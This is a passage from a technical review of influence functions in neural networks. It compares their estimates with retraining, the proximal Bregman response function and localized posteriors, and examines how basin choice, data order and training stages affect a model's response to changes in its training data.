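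They then checked what percentage of the ten most influential sentences for each test item came from the removed group. The best figures for the largest model were 86 percent for phrases like "there are few cars", 51 percent for words like "anymore" and 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself". A simple search for matching words found the reflexive sentences every time.

For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, the best figure was 35 percent. When one widely used method was applied to the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. These sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, or the ranking may have been wrong. Comparing labels can't show which is true. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one seed for each model.

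Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the same kind of sentence by retraining. They trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the text. They then retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order. As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. In total, they retrained 270 models.

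Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 comparisons, which covered every pattern in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Seed noise is very unlikely to explain such a consistent result. The influential sentences also did not simply help with grammar in general, since removing those chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

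Deleting 2.5 percent of the data worked in the grammar study but not in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. This may be because their models had already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so the remaining examples may have been enough to bring out the same behaviour. The models in the grammar study had to learn everything from the remaining text. The two studies also differ in model size, data and the behaviour they measured, so this explanation would need to be tested separately.

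The success with groups is also weak evidence about single sentences. Spread evenly over 60,000 sentences, a drop of 12 points is 0.0002 points per sentence. Dai and colleagues had about 1,200 test items per pattern, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy by about 0.08 points, 400 times as much. A leave-one-out test would need a more sensitive measure than accuracy, and even then the seed might affect the result more than the removed sentence does.

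Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't show that influence scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. They didn't intend their scores to be on that scale, because they divided each one by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient to keep a few extreme sentences from dominating the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues normalized their scores similarly. A team could use such a ranking to choose which sentences to remove, but would still have to retrain to find out how much the model changes.

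## What influence functions compute in a deep network

An influence function can disagree with retraining either because the calculation is inaccurate or because it accurately describes something other than retraining. To distinguish these causes, Bae and colleagues turned retraining into the influence calculation in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network. They found that the calculation was mostly accurate, but it described a procedure that, unlike retraining, keeps the network close to its present weights and outputs.

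### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Suppose a network has trained for K epochs and stopped at weights w*, and we want to know the effect of deleting training example m. The direct method is a cold start, which trains a new network on the remaining data from the original initial weights. Bae and colleagues change this procedure as follows:

1. Training starts warm, from w* instead of the initial weights. The difference this makes is the warm-start gap.
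2. A penalty (κ/2)‖w − w*‖² keeps the weights near w*. Damping the Hessian by κ has the same effect as this penalty. The change it makes is the proximity gap.
3. A measure of how far the outputs have moved replaces the training loss. Otherwise a warm start would change the network partly by resuming unfinished training. The difference is the non-convergence gap.
4. A linear approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic one replaces the loss. A formula then gives the new weights, with a linearization error.
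5. An iterative method solves the formula only approximately, which adds a solver error.

Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearization and the solver. The three gaps are differences between exact solutions to different problems, so a better algorithm wouldn't remove them.

The damping strength is easy to overlook. Koh and Liang found that the iterative solver LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues traced this result to the software, which used a different damping strength for each method and so solved two different problems.

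### The proximal Bregman response function

The result of the third step is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let a be the amount of weight taken away from example m, so that a = 1/n deletes it. The PBRF is the w that minimizes

(1/n) Σ_i D_i(w) − aℓ_m(w) + (κ/2)‖w − w*‖².

The first term measures how much the outputs have changed on the training data. If y_i is the network's output on example i at weights w, y_i* is its output at w*, and ℓ_i(y) is the loss for output y, then

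D_i(w) = ℓ_i(y_i) − ℓ_i(y_i*) − ∇ℓ_i(y_i*)ᵀ(y_i − y_i*).

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the old output. It is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of squared error and cross-entropy. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. In both cases the true label drops out, and the network's own predictions, including its mistakes, become the targets.

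The second term favours a higher loss on example m, and the third keeps the weights close to w*. When a = 0, both penalties are zero at w* and their sum is positive everywhere else, so the PBRF is w*, even if training was far from finished. When a = 1/n, a single example pushes the network away from w*, but the penalties resist changes to the weights and to the outputs on the training set, so the PBRF usually stays near the original network.

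A model with one weight shows how the influence function differs from retraining. Suppose the output is w for every example, the loss for a target x is (w − x)²/2, and the 100 targets average zero, but training stopped at w = 0.5. Deleting an example with target 3 moves the minimum from 0 to −0.03. Retraining from a warm start to the new minimum changes w by −0.53, but −0.50 of that would have happened without the deletion. With κ = 0, the PBRF and the influence function both give a change of −0.025. This is slightly smaller than the −0.03 shift in the minimum because the PBRF uses the example's gradient at w = 0.5, where training stopped. With κ = 1, the change is only about −0.013.

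For small a, the PBRF moves the weights at the rate

(G + κI)⁻¹∇ℓ_m(w*).

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average over examples of J_iᵀH_iJ_i, where J_i contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_i is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The full Hessian also includes the network's curvature, multiplied by the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the outputs. In the PBRF objective, the tangent term cancels that gradient at w*, so exactly G remains. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, G + κI is invertible.

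Many programs already use G in place of the Hessian for convenience. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the resulting formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF but only an approximation for retraining.

### The size of each step

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every version of the procedure for each. The cold start used the original initial weights, kept the original batch order for the first K epochs and continued for another K/2. The other runs started at w* and lasted K/2 epochs. They measured each step by the distance between the outputs of the networks before and after it, averaged over the training data. Distances in different rows of the table aren't comparable, because the networks' outputs differ in kind and scale.

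| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
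| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.668 | 6.520 | 5.032 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 7.530 | 5.956 | 2.864 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8.410 | 6.279 | 6.031 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps are much larger than the errors in every neural network. The warm-start gap is the largest for all four CIFAR-10 networks. For the transformer, a language model trained for only 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap is slightly larger than the warm-start gap. The transformer is the only network with a substantial linearization error. The gaps can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper limit on the distance between retraining and the influence estimate.

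The tiny errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Deleting one example out of thousands barely changes the PBRF, so a prediction of no change might also have an error close to zero. To show that influence functions capture the small change that does occur, their predictions must be compared across different deletions.

Bae and colleagues also varied the conditions for a network with two hidden layers, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the total discrepancy. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the calculation became more accurate but its target moved further from retraining. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. When they removed between 10 and 90 percent of the data, the linearization error rose sharply with the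 amount removed, so the close match for single examples doesn't carry over to removing a whole data source.

### Agreement with the PBRF and with retraining

For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with those produced by retraining and by the PBRF. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
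|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so most of the differences among the retraining results could easily be noise. The correlation of −0.55 is probably due to one or two extreme values, since the rank correlation for the same runs is 0.01. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance, although LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 shows that the ranking can be mediocre even when the Pearson correlation is high.

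A weakness of the retraining comparison is that both kinds of retraining involved 50 percent more training than the original network had received, so the measured changes include the effect of that extra training. Bae and colleagues call this effect a nuisance and say that influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining insofar as they leave it out. But retraining from scratch for the original number of epochs also avoids it.

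Bae and colleagues largely removed the effect of extra training in an additional experiment. They continued training twice from w*, once on all the data and once without the example, then added the difference between the two sets of weights to w* and measured the test loss there. This is closer to a warm-start retraining response because the two runs differ only in their data. For fully connected networks on four datasets, the Pearson correlation between this measurement and the influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run. Extra training therefore explains much of the apparent failure of influence estimates in these small networks, at least for warm starts.

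### How predictions fade

Schioppa and colleagues also compared pairs of continued runs, but they tracked the agreement at every training step. They first examined five assumptions behind influence methods and argued that four can be repaired or avoided.

- Convexity is unnecessary, because the influence formula needs only an invertible Hessian at a local minimum.
- The Hessian may be nearly singular or have negative curvature. In their ResNet the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularization was around 0.0001, far too weak to offset it. They recommend restricting the calculation to directions of large curvature.
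- The usual formula ignores the path of training.
- TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients from saved checkpoints, does use the path. But it leaves out the way a change at one step alters all the later steps, and Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.
- All these methods assume that the change in the final weights is proportional to a small change in the data. This is the assumption they couldn't repair for long runs.

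For stochastic gradient descent, they prove that the distance between the original and altered runs is at most

C h S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where h is the size of the data change, S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, C limits how much the data change alters the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the weights. The distance can therefore grow exponentially with training. But the limit is still proportional to h for a run of fixed length, so the theorem doesn't show that the derivative fails to exist. And since it is an upper limit, only an experiment can show whether runs really separate this fast.

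In the experiment, Schioppa and colleagues took partly trained networks and continued training them with extra weight on 16 examples. The networks were BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The distance from the unaltered run grew exponentially, at a fast rate at first and then at a slower one. In the slower phase for BERT, the logarithm of the distance rose by between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At their BERT learning rate of 0.00001, and assuming natural logarithms, the distance would grow by a factor of e every 770 to 3,300 steps.

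They then tested predictions for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They slightly reduced the weight of each training example in turn, continued training, and recorded how much each test loss differed from its value in an unaltered run with the same batch order and random numbers. At every step, they correlated these 512 differences with the influence scores from the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and oscillated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation with TracIn scores peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly.

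They repeated the test 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet, with different examples. The correlation also faded in T5, another language model, and in a vision transformer, where it started high. The decline was slower when they fine-tuned BERT with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, which rescales each weight's steps. Using a later BERT checkpoint made no qualitative difference.

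The choice of solver also mattered. Conjugate gradients, which assume positive curvature, gave correlations around zero throughout, so Schioppa and colleagues switched to a related method that does not assume this. Bae and colleagues could report small solver errors partly because the damped Gauss–Newton matrix always has positive curvature. Anyone who applies conjugate gradients to the full Hessian may wrongly conclude that influence functions have no predictive power, when the solver caused the poor results.

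These findings are compatible with influence functions closely matching the PBRF, whose penalties keep the network close to where it started. Schioppa and colleagues trained on the ordinary loss, so nothing prevented the runs from separating. How fast the agreement fades must also depend on the network, since in the small MNIST network that Bae and colleagues used, pairs of runs still agreed fairly well with influence functions after 500 more epochs.

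### Using influence functions for short fine-tuning

Schioppa and colleagues recommend judging influence functions by their predictions for a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and reporting accuracy as a function of the step. They consider retraining from scratch an incorrect test.

They also propose a use of influence functions that requires only a few fine-tuning steps. When a model misclassifies an input, a developer finds the 50 training examples that most support the wrong prediction, relabels them with the input's correct label, and fine-tunes on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected errors much more reliably than relabelling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2 percent on average and the number of steps fell by 6 percent.

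Both datasets were fairly clean, so the method often had to replace correct labels with wrong ones. Schioppa and colleagues therefore also tried it on a noisy collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They paired 14 misclassified comments with influential training comments that they judged to be mislabelled. Correcting the label of the paired training comment fixed the error after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs. The method is meant for correcting wrong labels like these, but 14 hand-picked cases are a small test.

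### A point and an average

The PBRF and the localized posterior both describe small departures from one trained network's weights. The PBRF gives one new setting of those weights, while the posterior response gives the change in an average over many settings.

Part of the connection is exact. Taking weight a away from example m changes the density of the localized posterior to one proportional to

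exp(−nβ[L_n(w) − aℓ_m(w)] − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The localized posterior peaks at the w that minimizes L_n(w) − aℓ_m(w) + (γ/2nβ)‖w − w*‖². With κ = γ/nβ, this is the objective that Bae and colleagues have after the second step, before they replace the training loss. This peak therefore corresponds to a warm start with a penalty on distance from w*. If training hadn't converged, the peak isn't at w* even when a = 0. Both posteriors compared in the posterior response have this shift, much as both networks in the paired runs have trained for longer.

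The first-order formulas also agree in a special case. For a quadratic loss and linear observables, the posterior response contains (H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹, and the PBRF contains (G + κI)⁻¹. H and G are equal if the outputs are linear in the weights, or if the network fits every example so well that the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is zero.

One could also build a posterior directly from the PBRF objective, with density proportional to exp(−nβ × objective). When a = 0, this posterior has a single peak at w*, where the curvature G + κI is invertible. If the network and the observable are smooth enough, the Laplace approximation then shows that the posterior response approaches the PBRF's as nβ grows with κ fixed. This argument doesn't require training to have converged.

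For the localized posteriors that researchers sample in practice, the comparison is only an analogy, because these posteriors use the ordinary training loss, often with nβ = 30, and their averages also respond to changes in the spread of the weights. The strong correlations between influence functions and the PBRF are therefore not evidence that SGLD estimates would also match the PBRF.

### Whether the PBRF is the right target

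Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and aren't necessarily fragile. They propose the PBRF as a gold standard for evaluating them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF partly because its objective is well defined for networks that have many more weights than examples or haven't finished training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF instead of retraining to evaluate predictions about groups of examples.

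The PBRF is useful for developing algorithms because comparing two programs that approximate the same matrix inverse against it shows which is more accurate, without the noise of retraining. The PBRF can also help find bad data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of their MNIST training images, then ranked all the images by how removing each one was predicted to affect the training loss. Checking the top 20 percent found more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, while checking a random 20 percent would find about 20 percent of them.

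However, the argument is partly circular as a defence of influence functions. Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF so that its linear approximation would be the influence function. A close match between the PBRF and the influence function shows that the approximation works for a small change, but not that the PBRF is what anyone wanted to know. Koh and Liang presented influence functions as a way to predict the result of retraining, and people who decide which data to use still need that prediction.

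The PBRF and retraining from scratch can differ when the deleted example was memorized. Suppose a network has learned an unusual training example m so well that the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output on m is zero. With a = 1/n, the loss on m cancels out of the PBRF objective except for a constant, leaving only penalties for moving away from w*, so the PBRF for deleting m is exactly w*. It therefore predicts no change, even in the loss on m. A network trained from scratch without m would not have memorized it and might get it wrong.

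*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that there is no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks. Bae and colleagues are convincing about what the formula computes, but this doesn't make it a forecast of retraining. The formula computes something fairly close to what a developer needs to know before fine-tuning an existing model for a few steps. But a team deciding how much code to include in a new model's training data would start from fresh weights, and the warm-start gap was the largest of the five differences in 8 of Bae and colleagues' 14 neural-network experiments.

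## How the course of training changes the response

Retraining from fresh weights on altered data may produce a network far from the original, depending on the starting weights, the order of the data and the stage of training at which the data change. Even in a model with a single weight, a loss with two minima can make the posterior response nearly 200 times as large as the retraining response.

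### One loss, four responses

Suppose the loss is (w² − 1)²/4 on q and ΔL = −w, so the loss on the mixture is

(w² − 1)²/4 − hw.

The observable is w. At h = 0, the loss has minima at −1 and 1, with a hill of height ¼ between them. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so each minimum moves right by about h/2.

| Procedure | Response of w at h = 0 |
|---|---|
| Posterior confined to w > 0, nβ = 100 | 0.52 |
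| Posterior over both basins, nβ = 100 | 99 |
| Gradient descent from one start, such as 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent averaged over standard normal starts | 1.30 |

Gradient descent started at 0.5 ends at the right-hand minimum both before and after a small change in the data, so its response is the rate at which that minimum moves as the data change. A posterior confined to the same basin gives the same response apart from a small correction due to finite nβ.

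The posterior over both basins responds much more strongly because probability moves between them. With a flat prior, each basin starts with half the probability. The new data lower the loss at 1 by h and raise it at −1 by h, which makes the right-hand basin about e^(2nβh) times as probable as the left-hand one. At h = 0.01 and nβ = 100, the right-hand basin has 88 percent of the probability.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the covariance in a way that separates the two effects. If basins U and V have probabilities π_U and π_V, the posterior response is the average response within the basins plus

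−nβ π_U π_V (φ_U − φ_V)(ΔL_U − ΔL_V),

where φ_U is the average of φ within U, and so on. In the example this term is about 100 × ¼ × 2 × 2 = 100. It is largest when the basins are equally probable, and it then grows in proportion to nβ, so raising nβ takes the posterior response further from that of retraining.

The linear prediction fails here even at small h. At h = 0.05 it gives an average weight of about 5, but the true average is 1.02 because nearly all the probability is already on the right. The response also depends heavily on the two minima having the same loss. If the left-hand minimum were 0.05 higher, the response would fall from 99 to about 3.

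Gradient descent ends in the minimum on the side of the hilltop where it starts, even if the other minimum is lower. The hilltop is at about −h. A run from −0.01 goes left when h is below 0.01, and the derivative of its final weight with respect to h is the usual 0.5 at h = 0. Once h passes 0.01, the run goes to the right-hand minimum instead, and the final weight jumps by about 2. Schioppa and colleagues warn that retraining might not reach the altered loss's stationary point near the old one. In this example, just past h = 0.01, that point is at −0.995, but the run ends at 1.005.

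If the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, their density at the hilltop is 0.399. Moving the hilltop by h sends a fraction 0.399h of the runs to the other side, and each of those runs gains 2. The average therefore responds at the rate 0.5 + 2 × 0.399 = 1.30. If the starting weights were a tenth as spread out, the rate would be 8.5.

An experiment could easily miss these jumps. At h = 0.01, only 0.4 percent of starts switch sides. If a researcher trains from 100 random starts on both the old and the new data, there is a two-in-three chance that none switches. The estimated response is 0.5 if none switches, but a single switch would raise it to 2.5.

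All four numbers in the table are correct, but they apply to different cases. The 0.52 is the shift for networks similar to an existing one, and the 0.5 is the shift when one particular run is repeated. For training from a fresh seed, the expected change is 1.30 per unit of h. The 99 would apply to a process that visits both basins in proportion to their posterior probability, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to do that.

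A Gaussian penalty doesn't always confine the posterior to one basin. With γ = 1 and a centre at w = 1, the left-hand basin still has about 12 percent of the probability, and the exact response is about 42. But SGLD started at 1 with a step size of 0.001 would take roughly six trillion steps, on average, to reach that basin. Any chain of practical length would stay in the right-hand basin, like the simulated magnet that stayed in one state, and give an estimate of about 0.5. With γ = 10, the left-hand basin has almost no probability, and the exact response is also about 0.5.

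### Which basin a network ends in

Nobody can map the loss barriers between basins in a large network, but researchers can train two copies and measure the loss between them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for some number of steps, copied the weights, and finished training the copies with different data orders and random image alterations. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. They counted the copies as having reached the same linearly connected minimum if the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends.

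When the copies separated at the very beginning, only a small network on MNIST passed this test. For the larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But the copies didn't need to share much training to end up together:

| Network and data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
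| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training every copy for a full-length run after the split, and the results hardly changed. *Model Merging* (2026) still presents this early stabilization as the standard finding for vision models.

Changing the data order is a large disturbance compared with slightly reweighting the data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested much smaller disturbances. They copied a network, added noise to one copy's weights, and trained both on identical batches with all other randomness fixed. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, either adding noise 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights or changing a single weight was enough to put a large barrier between the final networks.

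This sensitivity dropped sharply within the first 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through, only noise about 10 percent as large as the initial weights had any effect. A wider, shallower network with a slower initial rise in the learning rate was more stable, but it was still sensitive at the start.

A small change in the data alters nearly every weight at the first step, so it probably separates runs in the same way, although Kwok and colleagues didn't test this. If so, retraining on the altered data may give a network in a different region even with the same seed. The single-seed derivative can still exist, because each training step may be smooth, but it may describe only changes to the data far smaller than anyone would make in practice.

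A warm start avoids the most sensitive period, and fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch. But more pretraining didn't always improve stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and on two of the language tasks the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, a larger language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

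Basin choice causes either no change or a jump in the response of a single run, but its effect on the average over seeds is smoother. That effect is the sum, over basins, of the rate at which the share of runs ending in each basin changes, multiplied by the average of φ there. The sum is zero if that average is the same in every basin. A barrier between two networks therefore shows that a switch is possible, but not that it affects a given observable.

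### Flat directions and the memory of the start

A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't prove that they lie in separate basins, since a curved path of low loss may connect them. Earlier studies had found such paths between image classifiers trained from different starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected them between their networks too. Two runs may therefore end at different places in one long valley. If the valley floor is flat, the loss is the same at both places, and the start of each run can determine where it ends.

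A model that multiplies its input by a and then by b shows how this memory works. Let its loss be (ab − 1)²/2 on q, with ΔL = −ab. The minima are then all pairs (a, b) with ab = 1 at h = 0, and all pairs with ab = 1 + h on the mixture. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², so at h = 0 different seeds might end at different minima, such as (1, 1) and (2, ½).

These two models compute the same function, and with full retraining the product responds at the rate 1 in both, although a responds at the rate 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.12 at (2, ½). The products respond differently when the models are only fine-tuned briefly on the same new data. After gradient flow for a time of 0.2 from the trained weights, the response of the product is 0.33 at (1, 1) and 0.57 at (2, ½), because the loss curves more steeply at the second point.

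A localized posterior centred on each model would show part of this difference. With γ/nβ = 5, the linear formula gives responses of 0.29 and 0.46 for the product. A posterior over the whole valley would instead average over many values of a² − b², weighted by the prior.

Memory of this kind can give two seeds different responses even if neither changes basin. It also makes the average response over seeds depend on the distribution of starting weights, so changing the scale of the initial weights may change that average. Weight decay gradually erases the memory. In the product model, a penalty of (c/2)(a² + b²) makes a² − b² shrink as e^(−2ct).

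### The order of the data

The posterior depends on which examples are in the training set but not on their order. Large language models are often trained on each example only once, so an example's position in the run could matter a great deal.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider the effect of removing an example z from the single step t at which training uses it. To first order, the loss on a validation example v changes by

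η_t ∇ℓ_vᵀ [(I − η_(T−1)H_(T−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(t+1)H_(t+1))] ∇ℓ_z,

where η_k is the learning rate at step k, H_k is the Hessian on that step's batch, and T is the total number of steps. The gradient of z comes from step t, and that of v from the final network. Each factor in the brackets shows how one later step alters the original disturbance.

In a direction where ηλ stays at 0.01, each later step removes 1 percent of the remaining disturbance. About 37 percent is left after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. In a flat direction λ is 0, so the whole disturbance remains however early the example appeared. An ordinary influence function uses only the final network, so it gives two copies of the same example the same score even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last.

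If curvature stayed fixed, this formula would make late examples the most influential. Wang, Song and colleagues found a different pattern when they applied an approximation of the formula to Pythia-410M, trained on 1 percent of the Pile. Influence on the final validation loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. Early examples may matter so much because the network is changing rapidly and its later path hasn't settled.

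These scores are estimates, but an experiment on choosing data supports them. Wang, Song and colleagues picked training batches whose gradients resembled those of the validation data. Doing this only in the opening period, less than 4 percent of the run, gave about half the benefit of doing it throughout. Doing it only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, gave about the full benefit.

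Data order affects single runs. If every seed shuffles the data afresh, each example is equally likely to appear at any point in training, so the average over seeds doesn't depend on a particular order. But many teams put certain data near the end of training. Every seed then shares that schedule, so it affects the average too. Raising the share of code from 10 to 10.9 percent throughout a run may have a different effect from adding the same amount of code in the last few thousand steps, even though the posterior for the combined data is the same in both cases.

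### Examples that help early and hurt later

The same change to the data can have opposite effects at different times in training. Lee and colleagues studied this in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another.

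While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since dogs and sparrows share many features. Once the network began separating mammals from birds, the dog example raised the loss on the sparrow. Lee and colleagues saw this change of sign in posterior covariances at successive checkpoints, in a formula they derived for this network, and in retraining without the dog. They chose the sampling settings whose covariances agreed best with retraining, so the agreement between those two isn't independent evidence. The formula doesn't depend on those settings.

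They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time and measured the loss on the cat during each period. Removal raised the loss most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most at around epoch 6,000. These effects occur while the network is still learning. If training continues long enough, the network exactly fits all the objects it sees, with or without the dog, so the effect on the final loss goes to zero.

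Lee and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a change in training matters for a small language model's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile. In each altered run, they quadrupled the loss on tokens that continue a repeated sequence, but only during one 500-step period. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

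| When the extra weight applied | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| The earliest periods | Formed late or failed to form stably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change in when they formed |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The posterior covariance between losses on these tokens, measured in the unaltered run, roughly indicated when extra weight would help. Extra weight sped up learning when the covariance was rising quickly, and delayed or disrupted learning when the covariance was low. This is good evidence that a local posterior partway through training can give some information about the next stage. But multiplying a loss by four is a large change, and with one seed the experiment can't show whether extra weight would help during the same periods in other runs.

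A posterior centred on the finished network can't recover these earlier effects. Lee and colleagues warn that summing an example's influence over the whole training path may also hide them, because early help and later harm can cancel. Stages of training affect a single run, and they also affect the average over seeds if most seeds reach them at about the same time. If the timing varies widely, adding extra code to the training data for a fixed period may help some runs and hurt others, leaving a small average effect.

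Lee and colleagues used Bayesian theory to predict that influence would change between stages. They say the main theoretical gap is the link between that theory and ordinary training. Their experiments support the prediction but don't show that the theory correctly explains why training passes through the stages.

### Repeating the same intervention

If the stage of training matters, repeating an intervention from the same checkpoint should have a similar effect each time. Truong tested this in small transformers learning to add two numbers modulo 97. These networks fit the training examples long before they do well on new ones. The intervention tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it.

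Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 runs and continued training from each one three times, using a different sequence of batches each time. Every continuation had a control with the same batches and normal weight decay. The response was the difference in log test loss between the two. Truong then calculated how much of the variation in responses came from differences between checkpoints and how much came from the batches that followed.

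| Steps after the intervention began | Share of variation due to the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 |

At 500 steps, the effect on test loss typically differed by a factor of 2.3 between checkpoints, compared with 1.25 between different batches. Differences between checkpoints grew after that, but the variation due to batches grew much faster. The short-term response therefore depends mostly on the checkpoint, while the response of a single longer run also depends heavily on the data that come next. Averaging over continuations would reduce the variation due to batches.

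Truong then tried to find checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike, using 15 measurements of their weights, internal representations and gradients. These measurements improved the matches by 16.1 percent over matching on loss and the overall size of the weights, but scrambled versions of them did at least as well in 30 percent of control trials. So the fact that two runs look to be at a similar stage is weak evidence that they will respond alike. The study covers one task and a change to the optimizer, so responses to new data in a language model could be more or less repeatable.

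### Different weights, similar behaviour

Despite this sensitivity, independently trained networks reach surprisingly similar overall accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average test accuracy was 94.42 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points.

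Even this small spread came mostly from which images were in the test set. Jordan split the test set in half and selected the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks beat the average by 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the whole distribution of images was one-twentieth of the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

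The networks disagreed about individual images. For example, 36.2 percent of them classified one test image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. The share that got both right was 21.83 percent, almost exactly the 21.97 percent expected if the two outcomes were independent. Over thousands of images such differences average out, so networks can have nearly equal accuracy while making different mistakes.

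How much the path of training matters therefore depends on the observable. If φ is accuracy over a large test set, switching basins can hardly change it, so basin choice adds little to the response. If φ is the loss on one image, switching basins may change it more than the new data do within any basin. However, basins with equal accuracy may still respond differently to new data, and Jordan didn't vary the training data.

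Networks with different weights can also compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. The two-basin loss is a simple case of this if the model's output is w², because w and −w then give the same output. If the new data raise the best output from 1 to 1 + h, which corresponds to ΔL = −w²/2, the minima move to ±√(1 + h) and the output responds at the rate 1 in both basins. Single runs, the seed average, the localized posterior and the full posterior all give this rate, apart from corrections that vanish as nβ grows.

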